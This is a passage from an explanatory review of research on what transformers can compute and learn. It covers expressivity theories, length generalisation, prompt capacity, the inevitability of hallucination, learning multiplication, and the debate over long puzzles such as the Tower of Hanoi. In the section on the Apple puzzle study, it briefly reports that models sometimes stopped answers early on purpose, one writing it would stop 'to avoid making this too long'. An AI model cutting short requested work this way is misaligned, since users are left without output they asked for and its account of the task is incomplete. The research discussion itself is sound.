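They then ran three tests. In the first, they trained four-layer transformers on inputs of a given size, from 8 to 256, and tested them on new inputs of the same size. In the second, they trained on sizes up to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, trying 27 combinations of network size and method of marking positions. In the third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off. A task counted as easy if a model reached 90% accuracy at the largest size, which was 256 for the small transformers and 128 for the pretrained models. For most tasks, they corrected the accuracy for guessing. The table shows how many of each theory's predictions matched the results.

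| Theory | Same size | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

No theory fitted all the results, but predictions that a task would be hard were more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. In the first test, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right, against 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. Part of the gap arises because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard, so "hard" predictions were more likely to be right by chance. Another reason is that an "easy" prediction from TC0 means only that the theory does not rule the task out, and training may miss suitable weights even where they exist.

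Some tasks that were predicted to be hard turned out to be learnable. Small transformers learned majority and could do it on inputs eight times longer than any in training, so theories that forbid averaging over the whole input leave out something transformers can do. They also learned one-hop induction, and 5 of the 27 combinations extended it to the longest inputs, contrary to C-RASP's prediction. They managed two hops only on inputs of eight symbols, and never managed three.

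A theory can also predict a failure correctly for the wrong reason. Small transformers failed at parity, as four theories predicted, but they could not even fit their training data. Their accuracy on 65,536 training examples of eight-bit strings was between 49.7% and 59.1%. There are only 256 such strings, so a short table of answers would have been enough, and a limit on what the network can represent does not explain the failure.

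The pretrained models failed 15 of the 17 tasks. Predicting that every task was hard would therefore have scored 15, better than any of the seven theories, so C-RASP's score of 12 is little evidence that it describes these models. The pretrained models also failed on different tasks from the small transformers. At least one pretrained model could reliably tell whether a given link appeared in a list of links, which the small transformers did not learn when given only the final answer. The small transformers succeeded at majority, looking up an item by position and one-hop induction, but the pretrained models failed at all three as the lists grew. A large model's abilities evidently depend on its data and training as well as its design.

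When allowed a moderate amount of reasoning, however, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested, as the theory of chain of thought would suggest. The exceptions were nested brackets, binary addition and one version of the lookup task. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the bracket failures mainly to the demanding answer format, and some addition attempts ran out of tokens.

Davidovich and Ringel found a similar gap between what a bound permits and what a network learns. They trained transformers on small problems and then on larger ones, allowing only a slowly growing number of extra examples. The transformers kept up on sorting, string matching and induction, but fell behind on shortest paths, minimum cuts in a graph and parsing. Their bound on how much computation very wide transformers can learn to perform predicted the failure at parsing, but permitted shortest paths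 and minimum cuts.

### Reasoning over ever longer inputs

The proof that chain of thought can carry out any computation guarantees that suitable weights exist. In practice, developers train on examples of limited length and hope that the method carries over to longer ones. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied when this is guaranteed for an idealised learner that picks the simplest transformer consistent with all examples up to a certain length. If the written steps use a fixed set of symbols and common methods of marking positions, the tasks this learner is guaranteed to extend to longer inputs all lie within TC0, even though chain of thought can carry out computations outside TC0.

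This theorem doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, but applying it to the cups problem does, because nobody has proved that the problem lies outside TC0. A bigger assumption is the idealised learner, which searches for the simplest transformer. Ordinary training doesn't do this, so the result helps explain why long chains of thought go wrong but doesn't show that they must.

The trouble comes from two operations, finding an arbitrary place in a long text and finding the latest of several entries about the same thing. Kraus and colleagues get around the first by giving each position a distinct marker token. For the second, they record each change to a cell rather than its value. If a cell starts at 0 and the log contains "0 to 1" twice and "1 to 0" once, the model can work out by counting that the cell now holds 1, without finding the last entry. They proved that, with an unlimited supply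 of marker tokens, the idealised learner can extend the simulation of any Turing machine to longer inputs. The written record is only a constant factor longer than the computation itself.

They tested the idea on transformers with 25 million weights, trained on lengths up to 30. For parity, the model wrote alternating entries, starting with "even", until they outnumbered the 1s in the input. For 1101, it writes even, odd, even, odd, and the last entry is the answer. The model only has to compare counts, not find its place in the string. This format worked up to length 60, while the usual running answer failed. On the cup problem, signposts extended success to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved it further. These figures come from the best three training runs. Signposts in the prompt also generally helped three existing models, the largest with 70 billion weights.

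The barrier is less severe for practical systems than it may seem from the theorem. A real model reads a limited amount of text, and Kraus and colleagues note that it needs only about half as many signposts as its context window has tokens. A model with tools can also use a program to keep track of the cups. People don't face a similar barrier, because they can number the lines of a long calculation with just ten digits and compare two line numbers digit by digit.

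In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) makes the much stronger claim that a transformer's layer count and width set a maximum reasoning depth that no training can change. Guo estimates this maximum at between 19 and 31 for twelve designs. A limit this low is very unlikely to apply to every kind of step-by-step work, since GPT-5 kept running totals for far longer in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues.

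### How many outputs can a model produce?

A model that always picks its most probable next token gives one output per prompt, so it cannot produce more different outputs than there are prompts it can tell apart. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a bound. Inside the network, each prompt token becomes a list of d numbers. If these numbers lie within a radius r and the network cannot distinguish differences smaller than ε, prompts of m tokens can lead to at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different outputs. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^n sequences of length n, so beyond a length proportional to m, the model can produce only a tiny share of them.

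Suppose a transformer turns each token into 1,000 numbers, each with 1,024 distinguishable levels, and has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. One prompt position can then carry 10,000 bits, and each output token takes 16 bits to specify, so one prompt position can specify at most 625 output tokens.

Meyer and colleagues tested this by freezing a model's weights and adjusting one to five prompt positions, as free lists of numbers rather than real words, until the model reproduced a chosen text exactly. The longest text the model could usually reproduce grew almost in proportion to the number of positions, as the theorem predicts. Passages from books could be longer than random sequences, presumably because they are more predictable. In the models compared, which had at most 1.5 billion weights, the simple bound was about 8 to 20 times higher than what the prompts achieved. Refinements reduced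 this to about 5 to 11 times.

A second theorem limits how many different outputs prompts can produce, however long the prompts are. It requires a stronger assumption, roughly that the network cannot distinguish prompts whose overall mix of internal vectors is nearly the same. The researchers connect it with an experiment in which models trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens failed abruptly on longer ones. But with the numbers in the example above, the theorem guarantees unreachable sequences only at lengths that are themselves numbers with more than 3,000 digits. It therefore can't explain failures at ordinary lengths, and an obvious alternative explanation is that the models were trained only on short strings.

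Neither theorem restricts much that users want. Nearly all of the unreachable sequences are meaningless strings, and a user who wants a particular one can include it in the prompt. A model that can run code can copy a file of any length exactly with a short command. The counting argument also applies to any system with a limited number of distinguishable internal states, so a person who hears a short instruction faces the same kind of bound.

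### What a prompt can carry

A prompt may also fail to convey what the user wants. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats the prompt as a channel of limited capacity. It considers K equally likely tasks that are different enough that no single response suits two of them. If at most B bits of information about the task reach the part of the system that solves it, the average error cannot fall below a fixed quantity multiplied by 1 − (B + 1)/log₂K, when that expression is positive. For example, with 1,024 tasks (log₂K = 10) and only 4 bits getting through, the floor is half that fixed quantity, and neither more data nor a larger model can lower it. With 9 bits or more, this particular floor disappears.

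Their main example is a patient who reports pain on a scale from 1 to 10. Each number covers a tenth of the full range of severity, so a system can do no better than assume the middle of that tenth, and some error remains. But the patient could also write "between 6 and 7, worse at night", so the error comes from the coarse scale, not from language itself. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 could in principle carry 1,600 bits. Ordinary prose carries far fewer, but still many more than ten bits.

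The theorem is more relevant when users leave out details they have not noticed or cannot put into words, though a doctor who hears only "six" has the same problem as the model. Follow-up questions, photographs and records of earlier conversations can then supply more information, and Mguni and colleagues suggest images and external memory. The extra information does not remove the limit altogether, because the model still has to compress everything into an internal representation of finite size.

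A second theorem in the paper concerns rules about what a system may output. If a safety policy prevents a model from reporting a probability above a certain level that a patient needs urgent care, the model cannot give the right answer when the true probability is higher. This limit comes from the policy, so whoever sets the policy can change it.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Hallucination usually means that a model states something false as if it were true. In 2024, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli published a proof that hallucination is inevitable under a broader definition. They count any difference between a model's answer and the correct one as a hallucination, and they allow the correct answers to follow any rule a computer could calculate.

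The argument begins with a list of all possible models and a list of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answers so that the answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the answer to the second differs from the first two models' answers, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about all but a finite number of questions. The argument does not depend on how the models work, so it applies to transformers, to any successor and to a model combined with a search engine or calculator. It also applies to people if a computer could in principle reproduce their answers.

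However, the rule is constructed only to make the models wrong, and the proof gives no reason to think that facts about history or medicine follow such a rule. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, replied in 2025 that a model can abstain. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. It would not be very useful, and a model that answered a wider range of questions would have to identify the ones it couldn't answer reliably. Kalai and colleagues argue that current models guess partly because most tests give no more credit for abstaining than for a wrong answer, which developers could change.

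## Why do models fail to learn tasks they could represent?

Even when weights that solve a task exist, training may not find them. In 2023, for example, researchers presented multiplication of long numbers as evidence of a fundamental limit on transformers, but two years later a change in training was enough for a very small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers.

### The case for a fundamental limit

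Dziri, Lu and colleagues found in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. To test whether too little training explained this, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with answers, covering most pairs of numbers up to a certain size, such as three digits by three. The fine-tuned model was nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones.

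The researchers next trained GPT-3 on problems with the working written out. It was again nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed entirely on larger ones. Small networks sometimes switch late in training from memorising examples to applying a general rule, an effect called grokking, so the researchers also kept training GPT-3 long after its accuracy at familiar sizes had stopped rising. Two such runs cost $90,000 and did not improve its accuracy on larger problems.

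Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching parts of a problem to calculations from their training data, without learning the procedure. In support, they found that the model answered a test problem correctly more often when its training data contained the same partial calculations. A model can also get the first and last digits of a product right without doing the whole multiplication, because the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers and the first depends largely on their first digits.

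They also argued that errors compound: if each step has a fixed, independent chance of going wrong, the chance of a faultless calculation shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. This is true of any system that makes such errors and never corrects them, not only transformers. But they thought that writing an answer one token at a time made recovery from errors harder, and called this a "fundamental challenge" that step-by-step instructions could not resolve. They acknowledged that suitable weights exist for all the tasks they studied, and that their budget had limited how much data and training they could try.

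### What each digit depends on

The difficulty is easier to see in a small example, 12 × 34. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that a₀ = 2, a₁ = 1, b₀ = 4 and b₁ = 3. Column k of the answer collects every product aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k. Call their sum sₖ, and call the carry from the column to the right rₖ₋₁. The answer's digit cₖ and the next carry rₖ are then:

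cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) ÷ 10, rounded down

| Column | Products | Carry in | Running total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

12 × 34 is 408. The hundreds column has only one product, 1 × 3, but its digit also depends on the carry from the tens column, and therefore on all four digits of the problem. Changing 12 to 11 gives 374, so the hundreds digit drops from 4 to 3 even though the product in that column is still 1 × 3.

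When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth digit of the answer from the right depends on four digit products in its own column and, through the carry, on six more from the columns to its right. A model has to pick the right pairs of digits and combine all their products. The running total, sₖ + rₖ₋₁, summarises these products in one number, which determines both the digit and the next carry.

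### Where ordinary training stops

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues tried to find out exactly where training goes wrong. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with the digits written units first. When the examples contained only problems and answers, the model got fewer than 1% of new products right, and a 12-layer model did no better.

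The small model still got about 81% of individual digits right. It learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost almost at once, then the third from the right, but never the other four. The digits it learned first are at the two ends of the answer, where Dziri and colleagues had found shortcuts.

Bai and colleagues concluded that ordinary training had stopped at a local optimum, where no small change to the weights helps even though much better weights exist. This is probably because a middle digit depends on many products at once, so computing just one of them barely improves the prediction.

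Researchers changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the model that failed to learn the task, some digits that should have influenced the middle of the answer had little effect on it, so the model had not learned to use all the information it needed.

### Written steps that gradually disappear

A training method called implicit chain of thought gets past this point. The model sees written steps during training but must answer without them by the end. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the first version, in which a student model learned to reproduce the internal states of a teacher that wrote out its steps. This raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on products of five-digit numbers from 2% to 96%.

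Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler way. Their model first learns to write all the steps. Training then removes the first token of the steps, lets the model adjust, removes the next token, and so on. For 12 × 34 the steps are 48 + 360, which the model writes with the digits of each number reversed:

| Stage | What the model writes before its answer |
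|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 6 | nothing |

By stage 6 the model outputs 8 0 4 directly, which is 408 reversed. With this method GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million weights, multiplied nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. The same model trained only on answers got 29% right with four-digit numbers and none with nine-digit numbers. GPT-4 also got none right with nine-digit numbers, even when it wrote out its steps after seeing five worked examples.

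With this method and the same number of training problems as before, Bai and colleagues' two-layer transformer reached 100% on four-digit products. They then examined how it worked. Each layer has several attention heads, units that fetch information from chosen positions in the text. In the first layer, each head reads one pair of digits at a time, and the network stores information about their product at the position it is currently processing. In the second layer, the heads fetch the stored products needed for the next digit of the answer.

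The hundreds digit, for example, depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁, a₀b₂ and the carry. When the network reads b₂, one first-layer head picks out a₁ and b₁ while another picks out a₀ and b₂. The network has already stored information about a₂ and b₀ at an earlier position. The second layer then collects all three products when the network has to output the hundreds digit. Bai and colleagues could also estimate the running total from this network's internal state with a linear formula, much more accurately than from the failed model's.

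### Training the running total directly

If the failed model lacked the running total, training it to compute one should help. Bai and colleagues went back to training on problems and answers without written steps, but added a second target. As the two-layer model produced each digit, a linear formula applied to its internal state had to predict the running total for that column. For 12 × 34, these totals would be 8, 10 and 4. Training minimised the usual prediction error plus a weighted error on the running totals. The model then reached 99% accuracy.

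These successes show that the two-layer design can represent four-digit multiplication. Ordinary training failed because it did not find the right weights, so the circuit bounds on a single forward pass do not explain the failure. A shortage of layers does not explain it either, since the 12-layer model also failed.

Ordinary training also does better with more resources. GPT-2 Small, which reached 29%, was pretrained and then trained on ten times as many examples as Bai and colleagues used. Deng and colleagues also list MathGLM, an earlier model with 2 billion weights, which reached 95% on four-digit products without writing any steps. The result of under 1% therefore depends on the particular combination of network, data and training method.

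The order of the examples can matter just as much. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer that reads each number as a single token containing its binary digits. They gave it easy problems first and harder ones as it improved. It scored 0.99 on multiplication, where the score is roughly the share of digits it gets right before its first mistake. The same design scored 0.39 without this ordering.

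### Larger numbers than in training

The running total helps with multiplication because people know how to multiply and can specify what the network should compute along the way. For many other tasks, nobody can say which intermediate result is missing. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their fix is specific to the task and hope for more general ones.

Showing a model a sound procedure does not always help. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models on worked examples of particular methods, such as column multiplication or rounding and then correcting, and accuracy fell. They suggest that the models already had a well-tuned way of choosing between methods, which the new training disturbed.

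Success at one size also does not refute the main finding of Dziri and colleagues, because their models failed on numbers larger than those in training. Bai and colleagues trained and tested only on four-digit numbers. GPT-2 Small still needed some of the written steps for 11-digit numbers. Other changes to training and design have let models multiply numbers only two or three times as long as those in training, according to Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*.

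Wei argues that multiplication does not inherently depend on distant digits, since each step of long multiplication on paper involves only neighbouring digits. Wei arranged the products of binary digits in a grid and trained a network with just 321 weights to update each cell repeatedly from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network correctly multiplied every pair it was given, up to 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits. Transformers given the same grid learned each single update perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

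Wei's setup supplies much of the solution. The grid already contains the digit-by-digit products, and training shows the network the correct next state at every step. The experiment is good evidence that a network with a suitable structure can learn multiplication at any practical length from short examples. The setup is less useful for a general language model, which has to read problems as a line of text.

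General models can also be erratic as numbers get longer. In addition tests by Bie and colleagues, some models did better on certain longer numbers than on shorter ones. Many errors came from misaligning the two numbers, and for some models these errors recurred at regular intervals of length, probably because their tokens contain several digits. Accuracy at one length may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy even at nearby lengths.

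### Rules missing from the examples

Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers succeed by matching patterns from their training data. A stronger form of this idea is that transformers can only interpolate, predicting a new case from its similarity to known ones. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) introduces a test in which interpolation gives the wrong answer.

The test uses a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, that all update together in steps. A cell's next value is the parity of itself and its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1 and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray withheld the outcome of one during training. If the withheld pattern was 111, the correct outcome is 1, but the most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0, so a method that relies on the nearest examples will answer 0. Gray proved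 that several standard methods of this kind must fail on the withheld pattern.

The training data still contained indirect evidence of the withheld pattern's outcome, because the transformer had to predict four steps in a row, using its own predictions as the starting point for later ones. If it got that outcome wrong, some neighbouring cells were wrong at the next step, and training penalised those errors. A two-layer transformer learned the missing outcome in 8 of 80 short runs. In longer runs on the patterns that had failed at first, it succeeded 47 times out of 60. Gray examined two models that always got the withheld pattern right and found that both computed parity exactly.

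In a second experiment, a small transformer had to work out which two operations connected a set of whole numbers. Gray left one of the 49 possible pairs out of training. For the four pairs he analysed in detail, accuracy on the missing pair was 28% to 73% when the model learned to write the intermediate result, and 6% to 33% when it did not. Methods based on similarity scored at most 18%.

These results refute the claim that the transformer design can only interpolate, but they come from small networks and artificial data without noise. In the cell experiment, the training data also contained enough information to determine the missing outcome. Gray does not claim that large language models learn rules this way from ordinary text. He also accepts that transformers often fail on inputs longer than those in training, so the failures Dziri and colleagues observed on larger numbers still need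 an explanation.

### How current models multiply without tools

Models that answer without written reasoning still have trouble multiplying fairly short numbers. Most get more than 90% of three-digit products right, but five-digit products are beyond even leading models, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Balter and colleagues found that difficulty depends on a problem's total number of digits and its number of nonzero digits. They multiplied these two counts to get a score, which is 16 for 47 × 36 and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. Accuracy was often close to zero above 100. The pattern was the same when the numbers were presented as images or speech. The models could read or hear the numbers almost perfectly, so the failure was mainly in the calculation.

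Small models fail sooner, but their errors are not random. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with about 2 billion weights, got only 26.5% of three-digit products right. Across all problem sizes, its wrong answers differed from the true product by just 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still matched the correct one in being odd or even 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. The model seems to track exact digits less well than a number's approximate size and whether a digit is odd or even. The network that Bai and colleagues trained successfully also represented odd and even digits separately. But similar models from Google and Meta did not show the odd-even pattern, so it may not be a general feature of how language models multiply.

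Written reasoning makes a large difference. Kreitner and colleagues gave models numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use a calculator or code. An answer counted only if its first 15 significant digits were all right.

| Model | Accuracy with little or no reasoning | Accuracy with long reasoning | Average tokens with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
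| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% | 11,901 |

Kreitner and colleagues could not rule out that the closed models, such as GPT-5, secretly used tools such as calculators. However, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public, also improved greatly with reasoning, so hidden tools are unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Reasoning is an inefficient way to do arithmetic, since GPT-5 wrote thousands of tokens for a calculation that a pocket calculator does instantly.

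Newer models have continued to improve. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tests models on seven products, five times each. In an update from June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model had passed that last item in May 2025, but the answer key then contained a rounding error, so it is unclear whether models have improved on it. Models may also have seen this product in training, because the numbers are such an obvious choice. GPT-5's results are stronger evidence against the limit Dziri and colleagues proposed, because they cover hundreds of varied problems, many with far longer numbers than the three-digit ones GPT-4 often got wrong.

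## Does failing a long puzzle show an inability to reason?

A model that writes out its reasoning can in principle follow very long procedures, but a single wrong step may spoil the result. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models failed completely once a puzzle became long enough. Critics and defenders have since argued over whether the models did not know the procedure, could not carry it out reliably, or were given a flawed test.

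### The Apple experiment

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that keep the same rules as they grow.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty cell | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
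| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack, moving only top blocks | Roughly proportional to n |

They mainly compared models with and without thinking, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked the list of moves, and one illegal move meant failure.

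On the easiest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. The thinking models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed. Then they wrote less, although most were still well below their limit on output length.

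Models began failing the Tower of Hanoi at around seven or eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of its attempts with eight discs and none with nine. Eight discs take 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. The models still failed at about the same number of discs even when the prompt included the solution algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

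Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called the paper "pretty devastating". He thought it supported his long-held view that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. He noted that an AI program solved the puzzle in 1957 and that a bright, patient seven-year-old can learn it. He acknowledged that the argument is weaker because many people also make mistakes with eight discs, but he answered that people invented computers to do such tasks reliably, so a machine should do better. That answer is about reliability, though, and a mistake on move 40 doesn't show that a person is unable to reason.

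### Was the test fair?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. One objection was that the full answers were too long for the token limit. Each move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs but not 13. Models also sometimes cut their answers short on purpose. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

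Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs, but replied that models started failing well below the output limit. An eight-disc solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the failures began before the limit and suggested that models misjudge how much they can write. That could explain why a model stops before finishing its list of moves, but not why it makes a wrong move partway through.

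The objection to River Crossing was stronger. Apple had tested six or more pairs with a boat for three people, which has no solution, and had counted the models' answers as failures. Shojaee and colleagues withdrew those sizes, but pointed out that their models mostly failed with just three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions. Long solutions were not always hard to find. Gemini reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings but can be solved by repeatedly sending two pairs across and having one pair bring the boat back. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work.

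Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. They were very accurate and used under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data, so the models may have recalled them from memory. They compared writing a program to using software in an exam on integration. Even so, a model that can write the program has the procedure in a usable form, so its failures can't come simply from not knowing how the puzzle works.

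This also changes how to interpret Apple's test with the supplied algorithm. A model that already knows the Hanoi procedure gains little from reading it again, so its continued failure suggests it has trouble carrying out the steps. The Checker Jumping version is weaker evidence because the prompt described a trial-and-error search and left the searching to the model.

### A few moves at a time

If long answers cause the failures, asking for a few moves at a time should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting each prompt from the position the model had reached, but it still failed on puzzles with about eight or more discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, beginning to struggle at four discs. Their moves were mostly legal but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

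*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a simulated puzzle. The models moved one disc at a time, and the software blocked illegal moves and showed the new position. Both models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often got stuck in loops. The researchers ran each setting only once and used the non-thinking versions of both models.

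The models seem to have fallen into these loops because they had difficulty choosing a useful move from the middle of the puzzle. Su and colleagues also kept every earlier move in the prompt, including the bad ones, which may be another cause. Output limits don't explain the loops, and neither does losing track of the discs, since the software tracked them.

Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier mistakes can cause it to make more. Their running-sum task requires no planning, because each turn gives the word whose value the model must add. Most of the models they tested, with 4 to 32 billion weights, were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. They then replaced some of the earlier totals in the history with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.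 Larger models without thinking had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models with thinking did not.

### How small errors add up

Dziri and colleagues partly attributed models' failures at multiplication to compounding errors. If errors are independent and never corrected, as they assumed, a model that gets each move right with probability p will make n correct moves in a row with probability pⁿ. A ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete that many without error in about 36% of attempts.

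| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate can produce what looks like a sudden collapse. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the success rate falls from 77% with eight discs to 2% with twelve. Small gains in accuracy also greatly increase the number of moves a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues calculate that a model with per-move accuracy p can complete ln 0.5 / ln p moves half the time, which is about 69 moves at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%.

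However, a constant error rate does not fit Apple's results. With eight discs, the first error came after about 45 moves. At that rate, a model would fail about half of its five-disc attempts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve discs, even though it got past move 100 with ten. The chance of an error on each move must therefore depend on the size of the puzzle.

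Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. In their account, a network that should draw on a few earlier tokens also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors add up over a long text, and the network writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task, c, and two numbers estimated from the results: a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong, q. When q is 2, their formula reduces to

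accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this formula, taking r as 0.0001 for illustration, with independent errors that give the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Accumulated noise | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | more than 99.9% | 87% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy is nearly perfect on short tasks and then falls steeply on longer ones, even though the model works the same way throughout. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the discs at random so that memorised solutions would not help, and supplied a rule for choosing which disc to move. The move number is written in binary, and the position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disc.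 Move 4 is 100, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed on long runs, roughly as the formula predicted.

A good fit does not prove the mechanism, since the formula has two adjustable numbers and a variant with slower-growing noise fitted about as well. Another experiment supports the mechanism more directly. When prompted to tag each digit with its place in the number, which should make the right digit easier to find, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The formula failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but worked when the prompt imposed a single method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro otherwise switches methods as numbers get longer.

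Shojaee and colleagues at Apple replied that random sampling was not the main cause, because DeepSeek-R1 still failed at similar puzzle sizes when it always chose its most probable token. Choosing tokens this way removes chance from the output, but any noise inside the network would remain, because it affects which token is most probable.

### A million moves without a mistake

A model that sometimes makes mistakes can still complete a long puzzle if something catches its errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a thinking mode, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

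Each call to the model asked for one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no other history. The software collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were wrong more often. No program checked whether the winning move was correct.

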